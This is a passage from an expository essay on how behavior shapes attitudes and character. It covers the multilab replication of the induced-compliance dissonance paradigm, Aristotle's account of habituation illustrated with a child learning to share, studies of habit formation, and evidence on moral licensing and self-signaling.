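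Self-perception theory does not predict this. A pill that makes people tense doesn't explain why they wrote an essay, so the essay should have been equally good evidence of the writer's attitude in all three groups. In 1978 Cooper, Zanna and Peter Taves used real drugs. People who took a mild sedative changed their attitudes little after writing the essay, and a mild stimulant increased the change.

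These results did not rule out that people infer their attitudes from their behavior when they feel no discomfort. In *Dissonance and self-perception*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that each theory explains a different kind of act. They borrowed the idea that a person has a "latitude of acceptance", the range of positions around her own that she would also accept, and a "latitude of rejection" beyond it. Suppose Ana thinks the city should spend slightly more on its library. If she signs a statement calling for a lot more, which she also finds reasonable, she may infer that she is keener on libraries than she had realized. She will feel dissonance if she instead signs a statement calling for the library to close.

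To test this, they gave some participants an external stimulus to blame for any discomfort. When participants could blame the stimulus, those who freely endorsed a position they would normally reject changed their attitudes no more than those who had no choice. Those who freely endorsed an acceptable position still changed more, which suggests that discomfort had not caused the change. Ronis and Greenwald questioned the division in 1979. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper replied the same year, in *On the relationship of data to theory*, that neither theory alone could explain all the existing results.

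The division was an attractive way to settle the debate, but all of these experiments measured dissonance by comparing people who had a choice with people who did not. If the difference between the two groups is unreliable, so is the evidence about what makes it appear and disappear.

### The experiment in 39 laboratories

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a more rigorous test of induced compliance. They modeled it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten students per condition and found an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. They fixed the design and analysis in advance and recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, enough to detect an effect as small as 0.2 standard deviations.

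At almost every laboratory, the topic was a rise in tuition fees. Most students had rated the idea at least a week before the session, among unrelated questions, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). At the session, they read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase, had enough arguments against it, and now wanted arguments in favor. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs.

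One group was reminded that the task was completely voluntary, agreed aloud to do it and signed a form. The experimenter simply told a second group to start. A third group also had a free choice but wrote about other policies that future committees should look into. Everyone then rated the fee rise again.

The researchers excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose or would not be at the university the following year. They also dropped one laboratory where more than half the participants had refused or been disturbed. This left 3,822 people, 2,724 of whom had rated the policy both before and after.

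| Average rating | Essay for the policy, free choice | Essay for the policy, no choice offered | Neutral essay, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

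Choice made no difference to attitudes. Attitude change in the first two groups differed by 0.02 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval -0.07 to 0.11), whereas earlier meta-analyses had put the effect at 0.5 or 0.8. The result was the same when Vaidis and colleagues left out students who had refused or argued the wrong side, and it did not vary significantly between laboratories.

People who freely chose to argue for the policy moved about half a point (0.31 standard deviations) further toward supporting it than those who wrote the neutral essay, but on average they still strongly opposed the rise.

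Why it did so is unclear. The students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, as Festinger would expect. But they had also spent several minutes thinking up reasons for a fee rise, and may have found some of them persuasive. Among those who wrote freely, the ones who felt most uncomfortable ended up least favorable to the policy. This counts against the idea that discomfort drives the change, but doesn't rule it out. The strongest opponents may have been the most uncomfortable and the least likely to change their minds, and students who had already changed their minds may have remembered less discomfort.

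### Objections to the replication

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the second group had not really lacked a choice. Its members rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale, higher than in most earlier studies, and may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings and still claimed support for the theory. But the reliability of those earlier studies is in doubt, which weakens the reply.

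Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalyzed the data by how free the students said they had felt. Students who argued for the fee rise shifted toward it only if they reported feeling very free. Sleegers and colleagues replied that this is a correlation and that Pauer and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance. A student who hates the idea of higher fees might both feel pushed into writing the essay and keep the same opinion afterward. Another reason for doubt is that the reminder raised the students' sense of freedom by two points on average, so if that feeling caused attitude change, the reminder should have caused some too. Pauer and colleagues' objection holds only if a little freedom is enough for attitudes to change and hardly any students felt less than that.

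The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that students might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, that the essays were too long, and that an unrelated task at the start had made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if students had blamed their discomfort on something else, the difference between arguing for the policy and writing a neutral essay should also have disappeared, but it had not. And if a short unrelated task can remove the effect of choice, that effect will rarely occur in ordinary life, where people are nearly always busy with other things.

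Their best argument is that the earlier studies were too small. They found 104 published studies that had used essays and varied choice, with a median of 13.5 participants per condition. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is typical in social psychology, researchers need 86 per condition. None of the studies had that many, and none had a plan registered in advance. The pill experiment had about ten students per condition, and the test of the two domains had eight. Such a literature could contain hundreds of positive results and still be mostly wrong if researchers rarely published their failures.

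The Replication Index blog post *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods* continues the argument, disputing recommendations for laboratory methods that Harmon-Jones and four colleagues published in 2025. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, which other kinds of experiment support. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, including Vaidis, recommends studying people who care about animals but eat meat, a conflict that a registered replication has already confirmed.

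### What the missing effect costs each theory

The results are hardest to reconcile with the version of dissonance theory based on responsibility, because a student who has no choice is not responsible for the essay and should have no dissonance to reduce. Aronson's and Steele's versions have nearly the same problem, since writing under orders is little threat to anyone's honesty or self-respect. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that Festinger's original theory fits the results better, because it emphasizes inconsistency, and both groups of essay writers acted inconsistently. But an instruction to write is an external justification, which should have increased *C* in Festinger's ratio and reduced the dissonance. His theory fits the results only if the instruction was a very weak reason to write. The discomfort ratings are consistent with that explanation, since they were the same in both groups.

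Self-perception theory also predicts an effect of choice, because it holds that people discount what they do under orders. But the replication was a poor test of Bem's theory, which applies when inner cues are weak. These students had rated the fee rise at about 1.6 out of 9 on average before writing. The instructions also asked for arguments whatever the writer's own opinion, so the essays revealed almost nothing about the students who wrote them. Writing the essay was weak evidence of a student's attitude, as was telling the lie for a dollar, because nearly everyone did it. Even with a free choice, 89 percent wrote what the committee wanted, compared with 94 percent of those given no choice.

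Bem loses much of his original case for self-perception, which rested on explaining experiments of this type. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that his theory applies to acts within what a person already accepts, and that part of their proposal has not been tested on this scale.

The replication's results fit self-persuasion fairly well. If students came to view the fee rise more favorably because they had thought of good reasons for it, the change should not depend on whether they chose to write the essay, and it did not. Under this explanation, the essay's content changed their attitudes without students having to feel uncomfortable or conclude anything about themselves.

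## Aristotelian habituation: character is built by practice

Self-perception theory and dissonance theory are mainly about attitudes, and most of the experiments behind them take about an hour. Aristotle was concerned with character, which he thought people form over years of practice, starting in childhood. He set out his account in the fourth century BC, in the opening chapters of Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

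Aristotle says that intellectual virtues come mostly from teaching, while moral virtues, such as justice, courage and temperance (moderation in bodily pleasures), come from habit. Nobody has moral virtues by nature, because training cannot change what a thing does by nature. A stone naturally falls, and throwing it upward ten thousand times will not train it to rise. But moral virtues are not contrary to nature either, or people could never acquire them. People are naturally able to take on these virtues, and they complete them by habit.

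People acquire virtues as they acquire skills, by practicing them. They become just by doing just acts, in the same way that they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. Sight is different, because people have it before they use it.

Playing the lyre also produces bad lyre players. Someone who practices poor technique for ten years learns it thoroughly, and Aristotle remarks that this is why crafts need teachers. People who face danger likewise become brave or cowardly depending on how they habitually respond to it. Repetition strengthens whatever a person practices, good or bad, and makes it easier to repeat. In *Nicomachean Ethics* II.2, Aristotle compares this to bodily strength. Eating a lot and working hard make a person strong, and a strong person is best able to do both. People become temperate by abstaining from pleasures, and then they find it easiest to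 abstain.

The sentence "We are what we repeatedly do" is often misattributed to Aristotle. WIST, a website that traces quotations, attributes it to the American writer Will Durant, who was summarizing Aristotle in *The Story of Philosophy* (1926). The philosopher Jonathan Buttaci, quoted in Check Your Fact's *Did Aristotle Say, ‘We Are What We Repeatedly Do’?* (2019), calls it "Aristotelian in spirit but not in the letter". Taken literally, the sentence conflicts with Aristotle's claim in chapter 4 that a person can do just acts without being just.

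### Doing just acts before being just

Chapter 4 of Book 2 opens with an objection. If people become just by doing just acts, they must do just acts before they are just. But someone who does just acts would seem to be just already, as someone who writes grammatically would seem to know grammar.

Aristotle replies that even in grammar, a correct result doesn't show that a person has the knowledge. A person can write a correct sentence by luck, or because somebody told him what to write. He knows grammar only when he writes correctly from his own knowledge.

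Virtue requires more of the agent than skill does. A well-made table is a good table, whatever the carpenter had in mind. But a person who does a just thing acts justly only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and does it from a firm and unchangeable character ("formed and stable" in another translation of *The Nicomachean Ethics*). Someone who repays a debt because his father is standing over him does a just act without meeting all these conditions. A learner can therefore do just acts from the start.

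This removes the contradiction but leaves a harder problem. The learner's acts lack what makes an act virtuous, so it is unclear why repeating them should produce it. Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, divides Aristotle's conditions into five components. The virtuous person can identify the virtuous act in a situation, understands why it is virtuous, wants to do it for its own sake, and has settled dispositions both to act well and to feel the right emotions. It is easy to see how practice could produce the disposition to act. Aristotle attributes the understanding to teaching, and in the *Politics* he suggests that music helps to train the emotions. But as Curzer says, it remains mysterious how learners come to recognize virtuous acts and to want them for their own sake.

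Aristotle was sure that theory could not replace practice. He compared people who only philosophize about virtue to patients who listen carefully to their doctor but do nothing he prescribes.

### Virtue and self-control

Aristotle thinks a person who reliably does the right thing may still not be virtuous, because it also matters whether he likes doing it. In chapter 3 of Book 2, Aristotle treats the pleasure or pain that accompanies an act as the sign of character. Someone who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if he enjoys abstaining, but not if he resents it.

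In chapter 3 Aristotle calls the resentful person intemperate, but by Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he treats self-control (often translated "continence") as a separate state, better than vice but short of virtue. Suppose someone is sharing a cake with a friend, and the one slice left fairly belongs to the friend.

| State of character | Judgment about taking the slice | Desire | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
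| Virtue | It would be wrong | Content to leave it | Leaves it |
| Self-control | It would be wrong | Badly wants it | Leaves it |
| Lack of self-control | It would be wrong | Badly wants it | Takes it |
| Vice | Nothing wrong with it | Wants it | Takes it |

An observer who saw someone turn down cake could not tell whether she was virtuous or only self-controlled. Many people today would admire the self-controlled person more, because she had to struggle. For Aristotle, the struggle means that her desires still need training. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*, reads Aristotle as holding that giving in to temptation needs little explanation, since everyone starts out with appetites. On this reading, the harder task is to explain how some people come to resist, and how a few reach the point where nothing tempts them as much as the temperate or brave act itself.

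Aristotle relaxes this standard for courage. He asks only that the brave man who stands his ground enjoys doing so "or at least is not pained", and in Book 3 he admits that wounds and death are painful to the brave as well. A brave person may hate nearly everything about a battle and still not want to be someone who ran away.

### A child who has to share every day

Leo is five and owns a train set. Every day his father tells him to let his little sister Mia play with it for half an hour, and Leo complains. If Aristotle is right, a few years of this could help make Leo fair or generous, though scholars disagree about how.

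On the mechanical reading, repetition is enough to build character. After a year Leo hands over the train without a fuss, as he brushes his teeth. Aristotle gives this reading some support near the end of the *Ethics*, where he says that things stop being painful once they become customary. But Leo may have learned only a routine for half past one. It won't help him when two visitors both want the engine, or when Mia is about to throw it in the pond. Virtuous acts differ between situations, so acting virtuously by habit, as Curzer points out, means repeatedly doing the right thing rather than the same thing. The routine also doesn't give Leo any wish to be fair.

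In *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, Harley defends a "neo-mechanical" account against scholars who think that learners must be able to see an act as noble, and enjoy it as such, before they are ready to study ethics. If habituation only has to make Leo calm and cooperative enough to listen to reasons later, a year of routine might be a fair start. But he would then become just mostly through the later teaching, which is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's complaint about patients who only listen to their doctors.

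Burnyeat gives practice a much larger role. He takes up Aristotle's distinction between "the that", knowing that an act is just or noble, and "the because", understanding why it is. Leo first takes it on trust that sharing is fair. By sharing under guidance, he comes to enjoy it, and through that enjoyment he finds out for himself that his father was right. On Burnyeat's view, nobody has really learned that an act has value in itself until he enjoys it for that value. In his own example, which is close to Leo's, a person brought up this way can say he has learned that it is just to share his belongings, and mean it in a way that someone who has only heard it cannot. He still lacks "the because", which Aristotle's lectures were meant to provide.

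This would explain how practice changes what Leo wants. But Leo hates handing over the train. Curzer objects that learners mostly don't enjoy virtuous acts, because their desires are still untrained. And if Leo did enjoy sharing *because* it was fair, he would already care about fairness, which is what the practice was supposed to bring about. He may well enjoy his father's praise, but that is a different pleasure and could just as easily teach him to share only when someone is watching.

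Curzer thinks that learners improve mainly through pain, and he can cite Aristotle's remarks that punishment is a kind of cure and that the young should be prone to shame. Suppose five-year-old Leo refuses to share a train, Mia cries, and his father gets angry. After that, Leo shares at first to avoid a scolding. Later he feels ashamed of keeping the train even when his father is out, and eventually he regrets it without anyone pointing it out. Curzer's account fits a reluctant child like Leo better than Burnyeat's does. But a child can also learn from a scolding to hide the train. To become fairer, Leo has to shift his attention from his father's anger to Mia's tears, and pain alone doesn't ensure that he will.

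Other scholars therefore emphasize what learners come to notice. Nancy Sherman argued in *The Fabric of Character* (1989) that training a child's character includes training the child to see what matters in a situation. Richard Sorabji also thinks habituation requires thought. The learner has to work out what each situation calls for, and he gradually comes to like responding in that way. Leo's father might point out that Mia has been waiting since breakfast, or that yesterday she got only the broken carriage. After enough varied cases, Leo could work out what to do about the two visitors. But noticing isn't enough, since an observant bully also knows which toy his sister would miss most. Sorabji's learner must also come to like the right response, and how he does so still needs explaining.

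Hampson (2022), in *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle*, argues that learners don't need virtuous motives at the outset, because doing virtuous acts can transform their motives. Someone performing an act can discover something about it that an observer can't see. For example, Leo shares because he has to, and one afternoon he finds that building a tunnel for Mia is a pleasure of its own. This fits well with chapter 4, where Aristotle allows that a beginner may act at another person's prompting.

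Leo might also find that his track gets bent when he shares it with Mia. His father can make sharing more likely to go well by choosing sturdy toys and staying nearby, so Hampson's account probably needs something like the guidance that Burnyeat describes. A related chapter, *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos*, argues that it is misleading to call habituation "non-rational", because it consists of activity, which can draw on many capacities at once. In half an hour with the trains, Leo may wait his turn, watch Mia's face, lose his temper and hear an explanation, and it would be odd if only one of these could affect his character.

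Julia Annas compares learning virtue to learning a skill in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). An apprentice who only copies the teacher's movements won't know what to do when the job changes, so she has to understand why the teacher works that way and try to do it herself. On this view, Leo makes progress when he asks why he has to share, gets a proper answer, and a week later proposes taking turns with the engine. In *Aristotelian Habits* (2013), Makin likewise argues that practice may start with someone else's orders but can't continue that way. At some point, Leo's father has to stop telling him to share and see what Leo does. A sullen parent who changes diapers exactly as instructed is not becoming a good parent, and a chess player who reproduces openings to impress his teacher is not learning to play.

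Aristotle limits the comparison with skill. In chapter 4 he says that knowledge is what counts in a skill but counts for little in virtue. In Book 6 he adds that a craftsman who errs on purpose is better than one who errs by accident, whereas a person who is unfair on purpose is worse. Annas can fairly reply that she is comparing how people learn the two and how they reason in exercising them. But Leo could become very skilled at dividing up toys and still not mind when Mia goes without.

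Hampson's account seems the most promising on motives, because it doesn't assume that Leo already cares about fairness. Sherman, Sorabji and Annas better explain how he could handle an unfamiliar case. The mechanical reading explains neither his motives nor this ability, though it is probably right about the first few weeks.

### Practical wisdom

Even if Leo comes to care about fairness, he could still do harm by offering half his peanut butter sandwich to a boy who is allergic to it. Aristotle would say that Leo lacks practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to work out what a good end requires in particular circumstances. In Book 6, Aristotle compares people who have good natural tendencies but lack this insight to a strong man who cannot see and falls harder because of his strength.

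Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that learners need experience as well as habituation. Good habits lead them to aim at the right ends. Experience (*empeiria*) of particular situations lets them recognize where those ends are at stake and find a way to achieve them. Her best evidence is Aristotle's comparison of two kinds of soldier in Book 3. Citizen soldiers, who lack experience of war, stay and die at their posts, while professional soldiers, who have plenty of it but lack good habits, are the first to run when the danger becomes too great.

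Scholars disagree about how sharply to separate training desire from training reason. John McDowell holds that good habituation already produces a primitive form of practical wisdom, while Terence Irwin puts more weight on the distinction. Aristotle says Socrates was wrong to think the virtues were forms of practical wisdom, but right that they could not exist without it. He also holds that nobody can be practically wise without being virtuous.

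This looks like another circle, since each seems to require the other first. The most likely explanation is that they develop together. A child who cares a little about fairness pays more attention to who has gone without, and what he notices gives him more to care about. Full virtue requires both to be fully developed, but learners can have some of each long before then.

### Change without a belief about oneself

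According to self-perception theory, Leo would conclude from all this sharing that he is the kind of boy who shares. He may well do so, but in Aristotle's account practice changes what Leo enjoys, fears and notices, and it could do so even if he had never thought about what he was like. Chapter 4 requires knowledge of the act, not of one's own character. If Leo forgot all those afternoons, he would have no behavior to draw conclusions from, but he might still want to share when he saw Mia sitting on the floor with nothing to play with.

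The two accounts also differ on sharing under orders. According to self-perception theory, it should teach Leo nothing about himself, but Aristotle expects training to begin there. In the sticker experiment, preschoolers who had obeyed an order to share later shared less than those who had made a real sacrifice. This cannot test Aristotle's claim, because he was talking about an upbringing and these children had shared only once, in an experiment that lasted a few minutes.

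Accurate beliefs about oneself might even hinder habituation. Makin points out that people cannot sensibly choose an act as the way to do something well if they know it will fail. A general who knows that an advance will lose the battle can't choose to advance as his way of winning. Learners have to make real decisions of their own, yet they will often do badly. Makin's solution is that they are "self-blind" and don't realize how far they fall short. He expects this to be common among people who are still developing, and accurate awareness of one's own excellence to be rare. Such awareness belongs to magnanimity, Aristotle's virtue of people who rightly think themselves worthy of great things.

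Wanting to see oneself as generous can also spoil the motive for giving. If Leo grows up to give money away mainly so that he can think of himself as a giver, he is not choosing the act for its own sake.

### How long a habit takes to form

Nobody has tested experimentally whether years of practice produce virtue as Aristotle understood it, and psychologists dispute whether people's characters are as stable as he supposed. But researchers have measured how repetition makes an act automatic, the part of habituation that the mechanical reading emphasizes.

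Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, nearly all of them postgraduate students, to choose something healthy that they didn't already do, such as eating fruit with lunch or running before dinner. They were to do it once a day for 84 days, always after the same cue. On the study's website they rated statements such as "I do without thinking", which gave an automaticity score from 0 to 42. The researchers fitted each person's scores to a curve,

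$$y = a - b e^{-cx}$$

where *y* is automaticity on day *x*, *a* is the plateau that the score approaches, *b* is the distance between the starting score and the plateau, and *c* sets how quickly the gap closes. To find when someone gets 95 percent of the way to the plateau's height, set *y* to 0.95*a* and solve for *x*, which gives

$$x = \frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{20b}{a}$$

Among people whose scores fitted the curve well, the median values were *a* = 35, *b* = 30 and *c* = 0.042. A person with those values would start at a score of 5 and reach 95% of the plateau of 35 in about 68 days. The first ten days would add about 10 points, but the ten days after day 60 would add less than one.

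The median was 66 days, a figure that now appears in many self-help articles, often as a correction to the older claim that a habit takes 21 days. The number is shaky because it comes only from the 39 people whose scores fitted the curve well, out of 82 who provided enough data. Their times ranged from 18 to 254 days, and any beyond 84 are projections because the study had ended by then. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a review of 20 studies, found averages between about two and five months in the four that reported them, with individuals taking from 4 to 335 days. In one of these, only 23 percent of participants reached the threshold for a habit. Singh and colleagues rated most of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

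de Wit, Bieleke and colleagues, in *The Shape of Habits*, planned a replication with 800 people in four countries, partly because a median based on 39 people is so imprecise. They also planned to test an S-shaped curve, on which the first repetitions achieve little and the gains come later. That would matter to a parent deciding whether to give up after a fortnight.

Missing a day did little harm in the original study. The score fell by about 0.3 points and recovered once the person resumed. This is reassuring for Leo's father, who will sometimes forget. Habits can also fade. *What Makes a Habit* (Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues, 2026), a six-month study of 254 people during the pandemic, found that some habits grew stronger while others weakened.

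### Why an automatic act is not yet a virtuous one

Psychologists call an act automatic when it is efficient, or when people do it without awareness, intention or much control. Aristotle's virtuous person knows what he is doing and chooses it, so someone who hands over half her sandwich before she notices is acting from habit but doesn't meet his conditions. Practice can also form bad habits as well as good ones, as Aristotle saw with the lyre players. Checking a phone can become as automatic as eating fruit.

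Virtuous acts can be quick and effortless. Aristotle says in Book 3 that a person who stays calm in a sudden alarm is braver than one who had time to prepare, because the response comes more from character. Automatic acts also usually match what people intend. Rebar (2025) questioned people six times a day for a week and found that they had started 65 percent of their acts out of habit and that 76 percent were in line with their intentions. A just person may return a lost wallet without deliberating. The act is just because she would have acted differently if the facts had called for it, and because she cares about the owner getting the wallet back.

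In *What is habit and how can it be used*, Gardner (2024) suggests that forming a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting change in behavior. For example, a person can keep visiting a sick friend for years because she wants to, even if every visit takes some planning.

Lally and colleagues excluded questions about how often people had performed the act from their score, because the study prescribed the frequency. They also excluded questions about identity, because researchers disagree about whether habits are central to who people are. Their score therefore didn't show whether the fruit eaters came to see themselves as healthy people, which would have interested Bem. It also didn't show whether they came to like fruit. At the end of their twelve-week study, de Wit and colleagues added one question about whether people enjoyed the act more and another about their desire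 to do it. Aristotle would have started with those questions, then asked what people enjoyed about the act.

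## Objections: moral licensing and the dependence of conduct on situations

Bem, Festinger and Aristotle would all expect someone who has freely done a good deed to be, if anything, more willing to do another. But some psychologists have reported that people who have just behaved well feel free to behave worse. Some philosophers doubt that most people have general traits such as honesty or compassion, because conduct depends so heavily on the situation. If either group is right, a person's repeated acts may do little to shape their identity.

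### Good deeds as credentials

Moral licensing is the reported tendency to behave worse after behaving well. The classic evidence is three experiments in Monin and Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In one, about 200 Princeton students filled in a short survey. Some read five sexist statements about "most women", such as that most women need a man to protect them, and judged whether each was right or wrong. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject outright. On average, students rejected 4.15 of the statements about most women and 2.49 of those about some women.

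The students then read about a cement company that needed someone to bargain with builders. They rated whether the job suited one sex better on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and higher numbers favored a man. Men who had judged the statements about "most women" favored a man more strongly (5.1) than men who had judged the milder statements (4.4) or none (4.6). Women's ratings did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the statements had annoyed them.

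Chaiken and Baldwin used a similar trick of wording to lead people to see themselves as more or less environmentalist. Monin and Miller's students may likewise have concluded that they were not sexist, but that conclusion freed them to say something that could sound sexist. Licensing therefore contradicts the assumption that people will act in line with their beliefs about themselves, but not Bem's account of how they form those beliefs.

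In another experiment, students chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant was a white man, a white woman or a black man, depending on the group. Students who had a chance to choose the woman or the black man were then more inclined than the rest to say that a different job suited a man or a white person (4.8 against 4.4). Overall, 83 percent of students chose the strongest applicant, and the proportion was about the same in every group, so the choice was little evidence of a lack of prejudice. Like the students who praised a dull task for a dollar, these students seem to have concluded a lot from something most people would have done.

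Psychologists explain licensing in two ways. On the "credentials" account, which Monin and Miller favored, an earlier good deed changes how people interpret what they do next. Someone who has just hired a woman can see a preference for a man in a cement-industry job as a judgment about the industry rather than as sexism. On the "credits" account, good deeds earn people moral credit, which they use to permit themselves acts that they still recognize as wrong. A man who has given to charity might then feel entitled to cheat on his taxes, even though he still thinks cheating is dishonest.

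People could use these credentials to reassure others or themselves. To test this, Monin and Miller had a second experimenter, who supposedly did not know the student's earlier choice, hand out the second task. Students favored a white candidate about as much as when one experimenter saw both answers (4.8 and 4.9, against 4.2 without credentials). This suggests that people were partly reassuring themselves, but the experiment had only 30 participants in three groups. It is also debatable whether any of these students behaved badly, because Monin and Miller wrote the job descriptions to give them a respectable reason for their answers.

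### Larger studies and corrections for publication bias

Moral licensing looked well established for more than a decade. In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. They also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, and warned that researchers needed far more participants. An experiment needs about 165 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, but the studies they pooled averaged about 81 people in total.

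Small studies give noisy estimates, so if journals mainly print significant results, the small studies that appear will be those that overestimated the effect. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this in two ways. In one, they used the way reported effects grow as studies become less precise to estimate what a perfectly precise study would show, and got -0.05, or no licensing. In the other, they estimated how likely nonsignificant results are to go missing, and got a corrected effect of 0.18. They thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high. A replication of Monin and Miller's work at many laboratories, with more than 3,000 people, had meanwhile found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

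Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the hiring experiment with 932 people in the United States. They found almost no effect in the version about race. In the version about gender, they found the reverse of licensing, since people who had been able to choose a woman were roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less inclined to favor a man afterwards.

In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) drew studies at random from the literature, because any single famous experiment might be unrepresentative. They repeated the studies online with 2.5 times the original number of participants, and their final analysis covered 25 findings. Licensing had appeared in 73 percent of the originals but in only 8 percent of the replications (two findings, one of them marginal). Another 20 percent of the replications showed consistency, with good behavior leading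 to more good behavior, and 72 percent showed no clear effect either way.

These results give little support to licensing as a general law, but they are also a problem for rival accounts. If a single good deed usually changed how people saw themselves and then how they acted, more than a fifth of the replications should have shown consistency. Aristotle's account is the least affected, because he never supposed that one act would have much effect.

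*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), the widest survey, combined licensing studies with foot-in-the-door studies that used requests for help. Across 217 effects and 31,242 people, a good deed made almost no difference to later behavior on average (0.04 standard deviations toward licensing). But agreeing to a small request for help made people more likely to agree to a larger one, by 0.44 standard deviations. Licensing appeared only when the later act was bad, such as cheating, and that effect fell from 0.25 standard deviations to about zero after correction for publication bias.

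Ferguson and colleagues also analyzed 132 effects of starting with a bad deed. People who had done, recalled or imagined something bad were somewhat more likely to do something good afterwards, as if to make up for it. Bad deeds did not reliably lead to more bad deeds under any of the conditions examined. Aristotle would say that cowardly acts make people cowards, but an hour-long experiment may show the effects of guilt and still be too short to show a habit forming.

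A more basic limitation is that most of this research asked people to remember or imagine a good deed rather than do one. Of the 213 effects that Ferguson and colleagues could classify by type of good deed, only 75 came from studies in which people did something. Imagined deeds tended to lead to licensing, while real ones tended to lead to consistency. This difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for other features of the studies, so it may only reflect that foot-in-the-door studies always use real requests.

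Licensing may still occur when other people are watching. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues analyzed 115 experiments and found a much larger effect when participants knew that someone would see their responses (0.65) than when they were unobserved (0.13). After correction for publication bias, the estimates were 0.51 and about zero. This could explain why so many online replications failed. The result for observed participants rests on only 11 effects and 546 people, but Rotella and colleagues had predicted the pattern. If it holds up, licensing is mostly about reputation, and a person may rely on a good reputation without having changed her view of herself.

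### When one good act leads to another

Before the large replications, psychologists had tried to explain why some experiments found licensing and others consistency. In *Paying to Be Nice*, Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012) argued that people take a costly good deed as a sign that they are good and then act accordingly, while a free one shows them little about themselves and may even license worse behavior. They reported support from a laboratory experiment and a large field experiment. The argument follows from the odds formula, since a selfish person is less likely to do a good deed that costs something. It also fits the finding that preschoolers shared more after giving up a sticker they could have kept.

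Another proposal is that the effect of a past deed depends on how people think about it. In *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, Conway and Peetz (2012) had people recall good or bad deeds. Those who thought about recent deeds, or about the concrete details, tended to compensate, so that recalling a good deed made them less generous than recalling a bad one. Those who thought about distant deeds, or in abstract terms, tended to act consistently with what they recalled. "I drove my neighbor to the hospital on Tuesday" describes a completed task, whereas "I look after people" implies that there is more to do. The pattern held for real donations to charity.

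In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), Elizabeth Mullen and Benoît Monin grouped such findings under five themes: how abstractly people think about the past act, whether they see it as progress toward a goal or as commitment to it, how strongly they identify with the goal, whether they reflect on their values, and how ambiguous the later behavior is. In their view, people tend to be consistent when they connect the act with their values, and to license worse behavior when they dwell on what they have already achieved.

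The evidence for this account is weak, though the account is sensible and resembles Verplanken and Sui's suggestion that habits become part of identity when they serve an important value. Ferguson and colleagues sorted studies by whether the task drew attention to the person's identity or only to the behavior, and the two sets did not differ reliably. They also mention a failed attempt to replicate part of Conway and Peetz's work. In that replication, people who recalled a recent good deed gave more than people who recalled a bad or neutral one. If licensing itself rarely replicates, researchers may have spent years trying to explain when a largely illusory effect occurs.

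### Acting to inform a later self

Some economists have proposed that consistency and licensing come from the same motive. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec developed the idea in the 1990s and called it self-signaling. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole extended it in papers published in 2004 and 2011.

Suppose that a food bank asks Ben to help one Saturday. He may know that morning exactly how he feels about it. A year later he will remember that he went but not why, or how hard it would have been to refuse. He will then have to judge how much he cares from what he did, as Bem proposed. The model adds that Ben can see this coming. He would like to believe later that he is a caring person, so he considers what each choice will lead him to believe. (In Bodner and Prelec's version he is unsure of his values even on the day, and his own choice is news to him.)

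Ben may want this belief just because it is pleasant. Bénabou and Tirole (2004) add that it can also be useful. Someone has more reason to start a diet if she believes she has willpower than if she expects to give in within days. Refusing a biscuit then helps her beyond the calories it saves, because it protects her confidence that she can refuse the next one.

In a simple version of the model, Ben helps if

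$$s\,\big[P(C \mid \text{help}) - P(C \mid \text{decline})\big] > k$$

where *C* is the hypothesis that he cares, *s* is how much he values being sure of it, and *k* is what helping costs him, after subtracting any pleasure he gets from it. The difference in brackets is how much his choice will change what he later believes.

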